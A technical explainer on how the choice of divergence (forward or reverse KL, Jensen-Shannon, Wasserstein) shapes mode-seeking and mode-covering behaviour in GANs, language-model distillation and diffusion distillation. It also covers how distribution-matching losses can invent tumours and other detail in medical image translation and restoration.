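Under forward KL, the best Gaussian always has the target's mean and variance, which here makes it the broad model. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports that researchers have suggested this behaviour as a reason why models trained on forward KL produce poor images. Under reverse KL, a narrow Gaussian at −3 does exactly as well as one at +3. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that both are local minima, so which one training reaches may depend on where it starts.

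Reverse KL selects a single peak only when the peaks are far enough apart for the gap between them to matter. If the two Gaussians are centred at −1 and +1, they merge into one hump. A model with the mixture's mean and variance then has a reverse KL of about 0.01, compared with 0.34 for a model that copies the right-hand Gaussian.

### f-divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences:

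*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*t*), where *t* = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The function *f* must be convex, with *f*(1) = 0. Forward KL uses *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t*, and reverse KL uses *f*(*t*) = −log *t*. The family also includes total variation, which measured how easily an observer can tell restored images from real ones. Other members are the squared Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, and two chi-squared divergences. Pearson's divides (*p* − *q*)² by *q*, and Neyman's divides it by *p*.

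The behaviour of *f* at very large *t* and at *t* = 0 determines the penalties for the worst mistakes. Where the model puts almost no probability, *t* is very large. The term *q* *f*(*t*) equals *p* × *f*(*t*)/*t*, so the limit of *f*(*t*)/*t* is the penalty per unit of missing target probability. For forward KL this ratio is log *t*, which grows without limit. Where the target has no probability, *t* is 0 and the penalty per unit of model probability is *f*(0), which is infinite for reverse KL. The important property of each limit is whether it is finite, because adding a multiple of *t* − 1 to *f* changes finite limits without changing the divergence.

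For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, both limits are finite. It compares each distribution with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Since *m* is everywhere at least half of *p* and at least half of *q*, neither *p*/*m* nor *q*/*m* can exceed 2, so the divergence never exceeds log 2. In the original theory of adversarial training, a generator trained against an ideal discriminator minimises this divergence.

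Unlike an f-divergence, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart outputs are. An f-divergence compares only the probabilities that two distributions assign to each output, so replacing an image of a 3 with an image of an 8 counts the same whether the two images are almost identical or completely different.

### Li and Farnia's classification

Li and Farnia (2023), in *Mode-Seeking Divergences*, turned these informal labels into conditions on *f*:

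1. The limit of *f*(*t*)/*t* as *t* grows is finite, so a model can leave out part of the target at a finite penalty.
2. *f* doesn't become a straight line before *t* reaches 1. If it did, the divergence would be zero for some pairs of different distributions.
3. *f* is strongly convex from 0 to some point beyond 1, meaning that its curvature stays above a fixed positive amount.
4. The curvature of *f* varies continuously over that range and never increases.

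A divergence is weakly mode-seeking if it meets the first two conditions, strongly mode-seeking if it also meets the third, and uniformly mode-seeking if it meets all four.

The theorem behind these names concerns fitting a model with one symmetric peak to a target with several. If the divergence is weakly mode-seeking, the centre of the best model lies within a fixed multiple of the peaks' width from the centre of one of the target's peaks. If the divergence is strongly mode-seeking, the ratio of that distance to the width shrinks towards zero as the peaks move apart. The fourth condition controls how the bound on the distance grows with the number of peaks.

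To illustrate the theorem, Li and Farnia fitted a single Gaussian to a target with 75% of its probability in a peak at 0 and 25% in a peak at δ, both with variance 1. They increased δ from 0 to 8 and tracked the centre of the best fit under each divergence.

| Divergence | *f*(*t*) | Class | Centre of the best fit as δ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman chi-squared | 1/*t* − 1 | Uniformly mode-seeking | Approaches 0 |
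| Reverse KL | −log *t* | Uniformly mode-seeking | Approaches 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [*t* log(*t*/(*t* + 1)) − log((*t* + 1)/4)] | Uniformly mode-seeking | Approaches 0 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(1 − √*t*) | Uniformly mode-seeking | Approaches 0 |
| Total variation | max(1 − *t*, 0) | Weakly mode-seeking | Stays within a fixed distance of 0 |
| Forward KL | *t* log *t* | Mode-covering | Moves into the gap |
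| Pearson chi-squared | (*t* − 1)² | Mode-covering | Moves into the gap |

Under forward KL, the centre is always at the target's mean, δ/4, so it is at 2 when the smaller peak is at 8. Total variation fails the third condition because its *f* consists of two straight lines.

Wasserstein distances are not mode-seeking. Suppose the target has three equally likely outputs at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the model can produce only one output. The point with the smallest average distance to the corners is the centre of the triangle, which the target never produces. Squared distance also gives the centre, for the same reason that squared error favours the posterior mean. Li and Farnia prove that in two or more dimensions, the centre of the best fit can be arbitrarily far from every peak of the target.

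They also trained adversarial networks on targets made of 8 or 25 small Gaussians. When the generator could produce only one Gaussian, the networks trained on Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL tended to settle on a single peak, while those trained on a Wasserstein distance spread over all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the original adversarial loss scored 0.75 for sharpness and 9.23 for diversity, and a Wasserstein version scored 0.49 and 9.72. A second Wasserstein version, which constrained the discriminator differently, scored 0.66 and 9.70, so much of the difference in sharpness comes from something other than the divergence.

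The theorem describes the best fit overall, but training may stop at a local minimum. It also assumes that the whole target distribution is known. With a finite set of examples, each example is a separate peak, and the best fit under a strongly mode-seeking divergence would shrink onto one of them. Li and Farnia warn that a divergence can be too mode-seeking, and recommend combining it with a Wasserstein distance.

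### The disagreement about Jensen-Shannon

Before this classification, researchers agreed about the two directions of KL but not about Jensen-Shannon. According to Li and Farnia, Huszár (2015), Theis and colleagues (2015) and Lucas and colleagues (2019) considered it comparatively mode-seeking, while Poole and colleagues (2016) considered it comparatively mode-covering. Ke and colleagues (2020) thought it could be either, depending on the situation. Most of these claims relied on experiments or informal arguments.

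*Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) classes the Jensen-Shannon divergence as neither mode-seeking nor mode-covering. The paper gives each divergence two "tail weights", which describe how steeply it penalises large mismatches. The left weight applies where the model has too much probability and the right weight where it has too little. Forward KL has left and right weights of 1 and 2, reverse KL has 2 and 1, and Jensen-Shannon has 1 and 1, so by this measure Jensen-Shannon treats both mistakes alike.

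The two-Gaussian example suggests why people could reach opposite conclusions. With peaks at −3 and +3, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.13 for the broad model and 0.22 for the narrow one, so it favours the broad model, as forward KL does. If the peaks move to −10 and +10 and the broad model widens to match, its divergence rises to about 0.40 while the narrow model's stays at 0.22, so the divergence now favours the narrow model. Total variation switches in the same way, rising from 0.41 to about 0.76 for the broad model and staying at 0.50 for the narrow one. These figures compare only two models, but they are consistent with Li and Farnia's theorem, whose guarantee becomes useful only when the peaks are far enough apart. A divergence that is "mode-seeking" in their sense can still favour covering several peaks in some mixtures.

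Other classifications differ. *Uni-Instruct* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses only the limit of *f*(*t*)/*t*, so it counts Jensen-Shannon as mode-seeking and the Jeffreys divergence, the average of forward and reverse KL, as mode-covering. Li and Farnia left open how to classify Jeffreys, which fails their first condition but behaved much like total variation in their fitted-Gaussian experiment.

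The dispute also matters less for adversarial training than it might seem, because the usual method doesn't minimise Jensen-Shannon. In the original formulation, the generator receives a weak training signal when the discriminator easily rejects its outputs. Engineers therefore normally use a "non-saturating" loss, which gives a stronger signal early in training. Shannon and colleagues proved that this loss also changes the divergence. With a good discriminator, the generator approximately minimises KL(*m* ‖ *p*), which they call softened reverse KL. Its tail weights are 2 and 0, so it clearly penalises impossible outputs more than missing ones.

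A mode-seeking divergence may not explain why adversarial networks produce sharp images. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes Jensen-Shannon divergence as somewhat closer to reverse KL than to forward KL, but reports that adversarial networks trained on forward KL also produce sharp images from few modes.

### When the model can match its target

The two directions of KL gave different fits to the target with peaks at −3 and +3 because no single Gaussian can match it. A model with two peaks could match it exactly, and both divergences would then be zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a figure in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They first fit a Gaussian to a target with several peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the Gaussian on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it out. They then use a categorical distribution, which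 gives each small interval its own adjustable probability. After 400 training steps, both directions reproduce the target closely, including its separate peaks.

A language model also outputs a categorical distribution, with one probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, therefore argue that mode-covering and mode-seeking don't apply when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a process known as distillation. Their proof looks at the scores that the student converts into probabilities. The slope of each divergence with respect to the score of token *j* is

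forward KL: *q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ

reverse KL: *q*ⱼ [log(*q*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ) − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)]

Training stops when every slope is zero. For forward KL, this means that *q* equals *p*. For reverse KL, *q*ⱼ is never zero, so the bracket must be zero for every token. The ratio *q*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ is then the same for all tokens, and because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, it must be 1.

By the same formulas, training can take very different routes to this shared solution. On the doubtful plate, suppose a model gives the 8 a probability of 1% when it should be 40%. The slope for the 8's score is −0.39 under forward KL but only −0.04 under reverse KL. At a probability of 0.01%, the slopes are −0.40 and −0.0009. Reverse KL would eventually restore the 8, but its correction gets weaker as the model's probability for the 8 gets smaller. If training stops early, the model may therefore still lack a mode that the final solution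 would include.

In toy experiments, Wu and colleagues found that students trained with either forward or reverse KL matched the teacher after about 200 passes through the data. Early in training, forward KL fitted the most likely tokens better and reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones better. They trained real language models for only 10 or 20 passes, and neither direction was consistently better. On one set of test instructions, forward KL scored higher for a GPT-2 student (23.5 against 22.6) and reverse KL scored higher for a TinyLlama student (24.0 against 22.2).

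### Large networks are flexible but imperfect

The proof treats every score as freely adjustable, but in a real network the same weights produce the scores in every context, so improving the prediction after one sentence can worsen the prediction after another. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the shared solution requires a student with enough capacity and perfect optimisation, and that large language models rarely meet either condition.

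Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, built a toy model to test the effect of sharing weights across contexts. Each context has a fixed list of numbers, which a single table of weights turns into probabilities for the next token. With few contexts, the student could match every teacher distribution, and the direction of KL barely affected its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. With more contexts than the weights could fit, forward KL gave the student more entropy than the teacher, and reverse KL usually gave it less. But when the task became too hard or the teacher's distributions too spread out, reverse KL also raised the entropy.

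For forward KL, they also proved an exact relationship at the end of training:

student's average entropy = teacher's average entropy + remaining forward KL

The relationship also holds for the broad Gaussian, whose entropy of 2.57 is the target's 2.11 plus the remaining 0.46. For an ordinary language model, it implies that entropy equals the training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They conclude that pretrained models "leak probability mass outside the support of the data distribution" and do not become overconfident. This means that the errors of a model trained only to predict text tend to be mode-covering.

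The direction of the KL divergence also mattered in distilling real language models. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, using three teachers of different sizes. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. They ran each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

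Whether forward or reverse KL produces the better model depends on the test. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters reached a lower cross-entropy on real text with forward KL (2.42) than with reverse KL (2.70). That test favours forward KL, because cross-entropy is forward KL plus a constant. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), the reverse-KL student solved about 45% of mathematics problems straight after distillation, compared with about 40% for the forward-KL student. After reinforcement learning, the reverse-KL student fell to about 36% and the forward-KL student rose to about 45%. The paper attributes the decline to low entropy, which left the model with too little variety to explore other solutions.

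Mode-covering doesn't always make images look worse. In *Uni-Instruct*, forward KL and the Jeffreys divergence gave better FID scores. FID is a common measure of how closely generated images match real ones as a group. It also penalises missing variety, so it can improve even if individual images don't.

The direction of the divergence should therefore matter less the closer a model is to its target. Shannon and colleagues point out that all f-divergences agree up to a constant factor when the two distributions are close. Similarly, Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. *TMPO* uses this bound to argue that a small forward KL guarantees diversity. But the bound holds for either direction of KL, so a reverse KL close to zero also rules out the loss of any large mode.

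A fall in variety alone doesn't identify the divergence a model minimised, because the target may have become narrower. Supervised finetuning, in which a language model learns from example answers, lowered OLMo 2's entropy even though its loss is a forward KL. Zucchet and Linderman attribute the drop to the finetuning data, which is less varied than the pretraining text. GX-Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where the rewards and the regularisation strength help determine the target.

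## Why adversarially trained networks leave modes out

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained against a discriminator, and many GANs produce little variety. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete mode collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator may produce images that repeat the same colours and textures, or that show one dog from several angles. Mode-seeking divergences are a possible cause. Each of them is zero only when the model matches the data, so a flexible generator that fully minimised one would leave out no modes. Whether the divergence explains the missing modes therefore depends on how closely adversarial training minimises it.

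### What an ideal discriminator would achieve

Let *p*(*x*) again be the probability of an image in the real data and *q*(*x*) its probability under the generator. Training the discriminator *D* raises the following value, and training the generator lowers it:

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + Σ *q*(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*))

If *D* can take any value for each image, we can maximise the terms for each image separately. The slope of *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*) is *p*/*D* − *q*/(1 − *D*), which is zero when *D* = *p*/(*p* + *q*). Putting this back into *V* gives

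*V* = Σ *p* log(*p*/(*p* + *q*)) + Σ *q* log(*q*/(*p* + *q*)) = 2 JS(*p*, *q*) − log 4

The last step works because *p* + *q* is twice the average distribution in the definition of Jensen-Shannon. So against an ideal discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If it draws only 3s when 40% of the real plates have 8s, *V* is −1.06. Drawing both digits in the right proportions would lower *V* to its minimum, −log 4 ≈ −1.39.

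Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this minimum if the discriminator becomes ideal after every step and each update makes a small direct change to the probabilities *q*(*x*). Real training departs from these conditions in several ways:

- **Imperfect discriminators.** Any other discriminator gives a lower *V*, so the generator minimises a lower bound on the divergence. As *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out, lowering such a bound guarantees nothing about the divergence itself. A discriminator that always outputs one half gives *V* = −log 4 even if the generator is terrible.
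- **Limited samples.** With a finite set of images, a discriminator can learn to output 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that the generator's training signal may then vanish, because a constant output has no slope to follow.
- **Few discriminator updates.** Training the discriminator to completion each time would be too expensive and would overfit. Goodfellow and colleagues updated it once for every generator update, so it can lag behind.
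- **Shared weights.** Engineers update a network's weights, not the probabilities themselves, and the convergence proof doesn't cover that.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* uses a small game to show how two sensible updates can fail to converge. One player changes *x* to lower the product *xy*, and the other changes *y* to raise it. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If both players follow their gradients in infinitesimally small steps, the point (*x*, *y*) circles the equilibrium forever. With simultaneous steps of size η, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so the point spirals outwards.

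### How a generator chases one mode after another

The same kind of cycling can happen with the number plates. Suppose the generator changes a lot between updates to the discriminator:

1. The generator draws only 3s. The ideal discriminator's output is 0.375 for a 3 and 1 for an 8.
2. While the discriminator stays fixed, every image would score better as an 8, so the generator's updates turn all of them into 8s.
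3. The discriminator catches up. Its output for an 8 falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or 0.29, and its output for a 3 rises to 1.
4. The generator goes back to drawing 3s.

If the discriminator were ideal after every small change to the generator, the share of 8s would rise to 40% and stop there, because the discriminator would then give both digits a score of one half. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

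In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow describes the problem as a reversal of the order in which the two networks optimise. In theory, the generator minimises the value of *V* after the discriminator has responded optimally. If the generator instead optimises against a fixed discriminator, its best choice is to map every noise input to the one image with the highest score. Ordinary training doesn't enforce either order. The tutorial shows an experiment by Metz and colleagues (2016) in which a generator cycled from one peak of a mixture of Gaussians to the next and never learned the whole mixture.

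Metz and colleagues reduced the problem by "unrolling" the discriminator, which means updating the generator based on how the discriminator would respond over several future updates. Unrolling ten or fewer updates noticeably reduced mode loss, and the unrolled GAN fitted every peak of a Gaussian mixture. Unrolling brings training closer to the intended game, in which the generator moves first and the discriminator responds, without changing the divergence. This is therefore good evidence that the training procedure can cause collapse.

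Another weakness is that a discriminator that scores images one at a time can't detect when the generator draws only 3s, as long as each 3 is good. Salimans and colleagues (2016) therefore let the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch. The tutorial reports that this improved variety enough that other defects, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, became more obvious than missing variety.

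### Is the divergence to blame?

In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow dropped his earlier view that the Jensen-Shannon divergence makes GAN images sharp. He also argued that the divergence does not cause mode collapse, because GANs trained with forward KL still produced few modes, and GANs often use fewer modes than they can represent. Reverse KL can't explain the unused capacity, because it favours covering as many modes as the model can fit.

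The forward-KL evidence came from a method that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, developed to train a generator on any f-divergence. They replaced the discriminator with a network *T* that can output other ranges of numbers, and used the bound

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) ≥ (average of *T* over real images) − (average of *f*\*(*T*) over generated images)

Here *f*\* is the convex conjugate of *f*. The two sides are equal when *T* is the slope of *f* at *p*/*q*, which for forward KL is 1 + log(*p*/*q*).

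But a GAN with a forward-KL discriminator doesn't necessarily minimise forward KL. Nowozin and colleagues found it useful to update the generator by raising the discriminator's average output on generated images, as in the non-saturating loss. With the ideal forward-KL *T*, that average is 1 − KL(*q* ‖ *p*), so the update lowers *reverse* KL. If the networks in Goodfellow's example were trained this way, their missing modes are little evidence of what minimising forward KL does.

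Even without the shortcut, a generator learns only from scores on the images it produces. Forward KL may place a very large penalty on a missing mode, but if no generated image falls near that mode, the generator gets no direct signal to move there. This supports Goodfellow's point that the choice of divergence doesn't determine what the generator learns.

Experiments on simple data show that the choice of divergence does matter under good conditions. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. The best mean, calculated directly, was 1.01 for forward KL, 1.31 for Jensen-Shannon and 1.58 for reverse KL. Adversarial training came close, with 1.03, 1.29 and 1.56. In Li and Farnia's Gaussian-mixture tests, the GAN trained on reverse KL was mode-seeking, but the one trained on forward KL was not. With the original GAN loss, generators with more layers captured more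 modes, as one would expect if limited capacity was part of the problem.

These tests used data with one or two dimensions, and Li and Farnia updated the discriminator five times for every generator update, so their discriminators were probably much closer to ideal than one trained on photographs. In *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022), a model trained on images of handwritten digits with Jensen-Shannon produced only two distinct digits, while the same model trained with KL produced all ten. But that model also contains a density estimator, so it isn't a clean test of ordinary GANs. *Cumulant GAN* (2020) reports that reverse KL had still not covered every mode after 10,000 iterations, though it might have covered them with more training.

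The two positions are compatible. When a generator is too limited to match the data and the discriminator is nearly ideal, the divergence affects which modes the generator leaves out. But the divergence doesn't explain why a generator would produce far fewer modes than it could. The training procedure is the better explanation for that.

### Generators that ignore their noise

A restoration network can lose variety in a different way, by returning a single output for each input. Its outputs across many inputs may still include every kind of digit. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction for text-to-image generators, between losing variety for one prompt and losing whole modes across a dataset.

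Isola and colleagues' generator learned to ignore its noise input. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) cite several other conditional GANs that also became nearly deterministic, and note that many engineers now leave the noise out. Some applications also call for a single restoration.

The regression loss encourages a generator to ignore noise, because sampling from the posterior gives a higher expected squared error than always outputting the posterior mean. A conditional discriminator should penalise the missing outputs, but a training set usually contains only one true output for each input. The discriminator therefore has to learn from similar inputs that other outputs were possible, and it never receives several outputs for the same input together.

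### Why a realistic deterministic restorer can be unstable

A network that ignores the noise can also become sensitive to tiny changes in its input if its outputs must be both realistic and consistent with their inputs. Suppose that, of a thousand almost identical photographs of blurred plates, 600 come from plates with a 3 and 400 from plates with an 8. To match real pairs of blurred and sharp plates, the network should return a 3 for about 600 of them and an 8 for about 400. Without a random input, it can do this only by using tiny differences between the photographs, such as random variation in a few pixels, so a change too small to see could switch its output from a 3 to an 8.

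Ohayon and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let *W* be the Wasserstein distance between pairs of restored images and their inputs and pairs of true images and their inputs. Let *K* be the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the input doesn't fully determine the true image, every deterministic restorer with *W* below a chosen limit satisfies

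*K* ≥ *m*₁/√*W* − *m*₂

The positive constants *m*₁ and *m*₂ depend on the problem and the chosen limit. As *W* approaches zero, *K* must grow without bound. The theorem can't be used to determine how unstable a particular network is unless the constants are known.

Outputs can be realistic without this instability. In the earlier Gaussian example, multiplying the noisy input by 0.71 made the outputs realistic, and a small change in the input changes the output by only 0.71 times as much. But the input-output *pairs* are still unrealistic, because each input always gives the same output, while the true value can vary for the same input. Ohayon and colleagues trained a denoiser on the same Gaussian problem, using a conditional discriminator and a penalty for reacting to small changes in the input. The weaker the penalty, the more erratic the denoiser became.

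Ohayon and colleagues found the same pattern in well-known super-resolution networks, including some whose discriminators never saw the input. Networks with a smaller distance *W* were less resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to alter the output. An attacker could exploit this instability to change the decision of a system that analyses restored images. The researchers also used it themselves. They slightly altered an input to obtain several possible restorations from a network that otherwise gives only one.

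### Precision and recall

A single score can't show whether a generator produces bad images or misses good ones. Sajjadi and colleagues (2018) and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019), whom Li and Farnia cite, proposed measuring these failures separately, using precision and recall. Roughly, precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces.

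Consider two generators for the plates that are 60% 3s and 40% 8s:

| Generator | Precision | Recall | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws only 3s | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Draws 40% smears, and otherwise 3s and 8s in the right proportions | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |

The distance is the same, even though one generator never draws an 8 and the other often draws something that isn't a digit. FID also combines quality and coverage in one number. Li and Farnia note that large comparisons found similar FID scores for different kinds of GAN, but those GANs may still have differed in quality and variety. Recall in this sense ignores proportions, so a generator that drew an 8 once in a thousand plates could still have a recall of 100%.

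### Adversarial losses in few-step diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for much image generation, but developers still use discriminators to help make diffusion models fast. A diffusion model may need 50 denoising steps to make an image. Developers distil it into a student model that generates images in a few steps, often with an adversarial loss to keep them sharp.

DMD2, a widely used method, combines an adversarial loss with distribution matching, which minimises the reverse KL between the student's outputs and the teacher's. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* that several recent large models, including Qwen-Image and Z-Image, use this method. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) replaces the reverse KL with a discriminator.

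The discriminator in DMD2 adds information from real images, partly to compensate for reverse KL's failure to recover dropped modes. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) describes the discriminator as only a partial and unstable remedy. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) finds that an adversarial loss only "sometimes" increases image variety.

In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025), changing from reverse to forward KL lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.07 to 3.76 (lower is better). Keeping reverse KL and adding an adversarial loss lowered it to 2.13, but FID alone can't show whether the adversarial loss improved image quality, variety or both. On a much larger dataset, forward KL trained unstably and scored 8.70, compared with 7.45 for Jensen-Shannon. The paper suggests that the discriminator's estimates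 of *p*/*q* may have been inaccurate. If so, this is another case of an imperfect discriminator undermining the choice of divergence.

Wang and colleagues measured coverage more directly with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* images satisfies a prompt. It is the average of 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* over all prompts, where *s* is the chance that a single image satisfies the prompt. A model that always succeeds on 60% of prompts and always fails on the rest scores 60% for any *k*, whereas one that succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt scores 30% with one image and 94% with eight.

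They compared five few-step students with their teachers on four benchmarks, making 256 images for each prompt. On the three benchmarks with graded scores, they used the expected best score among *k* images. With one image, the student scored higher in all 20 comparisons. As the number of images grew, the teacher overtook it in 16. Only LCM-SDXL stayed ahead of its teacher, on all four benchmarks. It learns to shorten the teacher's denoising path and has no distribution-matching loss.

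These students differ in much more than their losses, so Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step student with three different losses:

- **DMD2** gained coverage early in training and then lost it, while its images for each prompt became more alike.
- **ADD**, which uses an adversarial loss without distribution matching, beat the teacher with up to 16 images per prompt but fell behind with 32 or 64. Its variety stayed fairly steady during training, at a level well below the teacher's.
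- **MeanFlow**, a regression on the teacher's denoising path with no discriminator, kept its variety and stayed ahead of the teacher throughout.

The ADD result shows that this loss of coverage can occur without distribution matching. It doesn't settle whether the discriminator's divergence or the training procedure is responsible, though ADD's variety stayed steady, which doesn't look like the progressive loss seen with DMD2. A narrow range of images also doesn't prove that a model was trained with a discriminator, because classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, had a similar effect on SD3.5-Large. Strong guidance gave the best results with one image, but moderate guidance did better after a few more. Guidance also made DMD2's decline worse, but the decline occurred even at the lowest guidance setting.

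The pattern also appears in video, where students trained by distribution matching at first scored higher than their teacher, Wan, but fell behind as the number of samples grew. A student trained to follow the teacher's denoising path caught up with the teacher on how well its videos matched their prompts, but its visual quality remained lower. Pass@*k* and the related best-of-*k* score measure only the variety that helps to satisfy a benchmark, so they can miss other differences. Wang and colleagues also compared images directly, using three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its few-step student both always satisfied. The teacher's images were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's.

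*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) traces most of the student's lost variety to the first denoising step. Adding a small learned adjustment to that step restored much of the variety without changing any later step, though some quality scores fell. The later steps could therefore still produce varied images, so a lack of capacity in those steps can't explain most of the loss.

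## Invented detail in medical scans, restored images and simulated flows

A network can reproduce every kind of image in its training data, in exactly the right proportions, and still add a tumour to a healthy patient's scan. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) was an early demonstration of how this happens.

### Tumours that followed the training mix

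MRI scanners can record several kinds of image of the same brain, including Flair and T1. Researchers had begun to train networks to turn one kind into another, often for doctors to read. Cohen, Luck and Honari trained networks to turn Flair images into T1 images, using 1,700 synthetic brain slices, half of them with a tumour. They built their training sets from 1,400 of the slices and kept the other 300 for testing.

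They compared three training losses:

- CycleGAN learns from separate collections of Flair and T1 images, without knowing which belong together. Its discriminator receives only T1 images. A second network translates each output back into a Flair image, and a "cycle consistency" loss penalises any difference from the original.
- A conditional GAN learns from matching pairs, and its discriminator receives both images.
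- L1 alone, with no discriminator, also learns from matching pairs.

The study trained 11 networks for each of three losses, 33 in all, raising the share of T1 training images with a tumour from 0% to 100% across each set. For CycleGAN, half of the Flair training images were always healthy, while the paired methods needed the same mix in their Flair and T1 images. A classifier with 80% accuracy, used in place of a doctor, then checked the translated test images for tumours.

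CycleGAN's output images were diagnosed with tumours more often when a larger share of its T1 training images contained tumours. It erased tumours when trained on healthy T1 images and added them to healthy brains when trained only on images with tumours. Diagnoses of the conditional GAN's images varied less, but its pixel error still changed with the training mix, and the tumours in its example images grew as the share of tumours in the training data increased. The L1 model was least affected by the mix.

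CycleGAN's behaviour follows from its discriminator. Suppose 80% of the T1 training images have tumours. A faithful translator would produce tumours in 50% of its outputs, because half of the Flair images have them. The ideal discriminator would then output 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, for an image with a tumour and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, for a healthy one. The generator can therefore improve its score by adding tumours. To match the T1 collection exactly, it must add them to at least 60% of the healthy brains. The cycle loss should discourage this, since the return translation must recover the healthy original. But Cohen, Luck and Honari point out that a generator can change what the image appears to show while encoding in it the information needed for the return translation.

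Better mode coverage would not prevent this error. A generator that matched the 80% collection perfectly would have zero forward and reverse KL but would still add tumours to healthy patients' scans, because the target distribution is wrong for those patients. The error occurs because the judge doesn't receive the Flair scan and so can't distinguish an invented tumour from a real one.

L1 avoids most of the problem because it compares each output with the true T1 image of the same brain. If the Flair scan clearly shows a tumour, the best output under L1 contains one, however rare tumours are in the training set. But when the training set had no tumours, the network couldn't learn how they look in T1, and it failed on the test images that had one. When every training image had a tumour, the network could still translate healthy brains, probably because those images also contain plenty of healthy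 tissue.

L1 would also follow the training mix if the scans were ambiguous. For example, a faint shadow might appear in 20% of scans with a tumour and 5% of scans without one. If half of the training scans had tumours, 80% of the scans with a shadow would have one. If only 10% of the training scans had tumours, that figure would be 31%. L1 favours the likelier answer, so a model trained with it would draw the tumour in the first case and leave it out in the second. When the Flair scan leaves no doubt, however, the mix should affect neither L1 nor an ideal conditional discriminator. Cohen, Luck and Honari suggest that a real discriminator devotes more or less of its capacity to tumours as their share of the training scans changes.

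The experiment is deliberately extreme, and the paper calls its main illustration a caricature. The classifier mislabels one image in five, but a constant error rate wouldn't produce the steady rise across 11 training mixes. The pixel error also favours L1, because L1 is trained to minimise it. The paper recommends that doctors not interpret such translated images directly, but does not object to using them as extra training data.

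In a less contrived case, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration used SRGAN to enlarge abdominal CT images fourfold (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*). One output shows two loops of bowel where the patient has one, along with a plaque-like structure that isn't there. Both errors look like ordinary anatomy and become clear only next to the full-resolution scan. Errors this small barely affect PSNR, which averages over the whole image. *HalluGen* makes the same criticism of measures based on another network's features.

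### Realism and the spread of possible errors

The extra bowel loop is an error on a single scan. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, whose first author is a different Cohen, look for a general limit on how reliable a realistic restoration can be. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which expresses how widely a distribution is spread on the same scale as a variance:

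*N* = e^(2*h*/*d*) / (2πe)

Here *h* is the distribution's entropy and *d* is the number of values in the image. For a single Gaussian value, *N* is the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the true image given the degraded image. In the earlier denoising example, where the true value and the noise both had a variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.5, so the inherent uncertainty is also 0.5.

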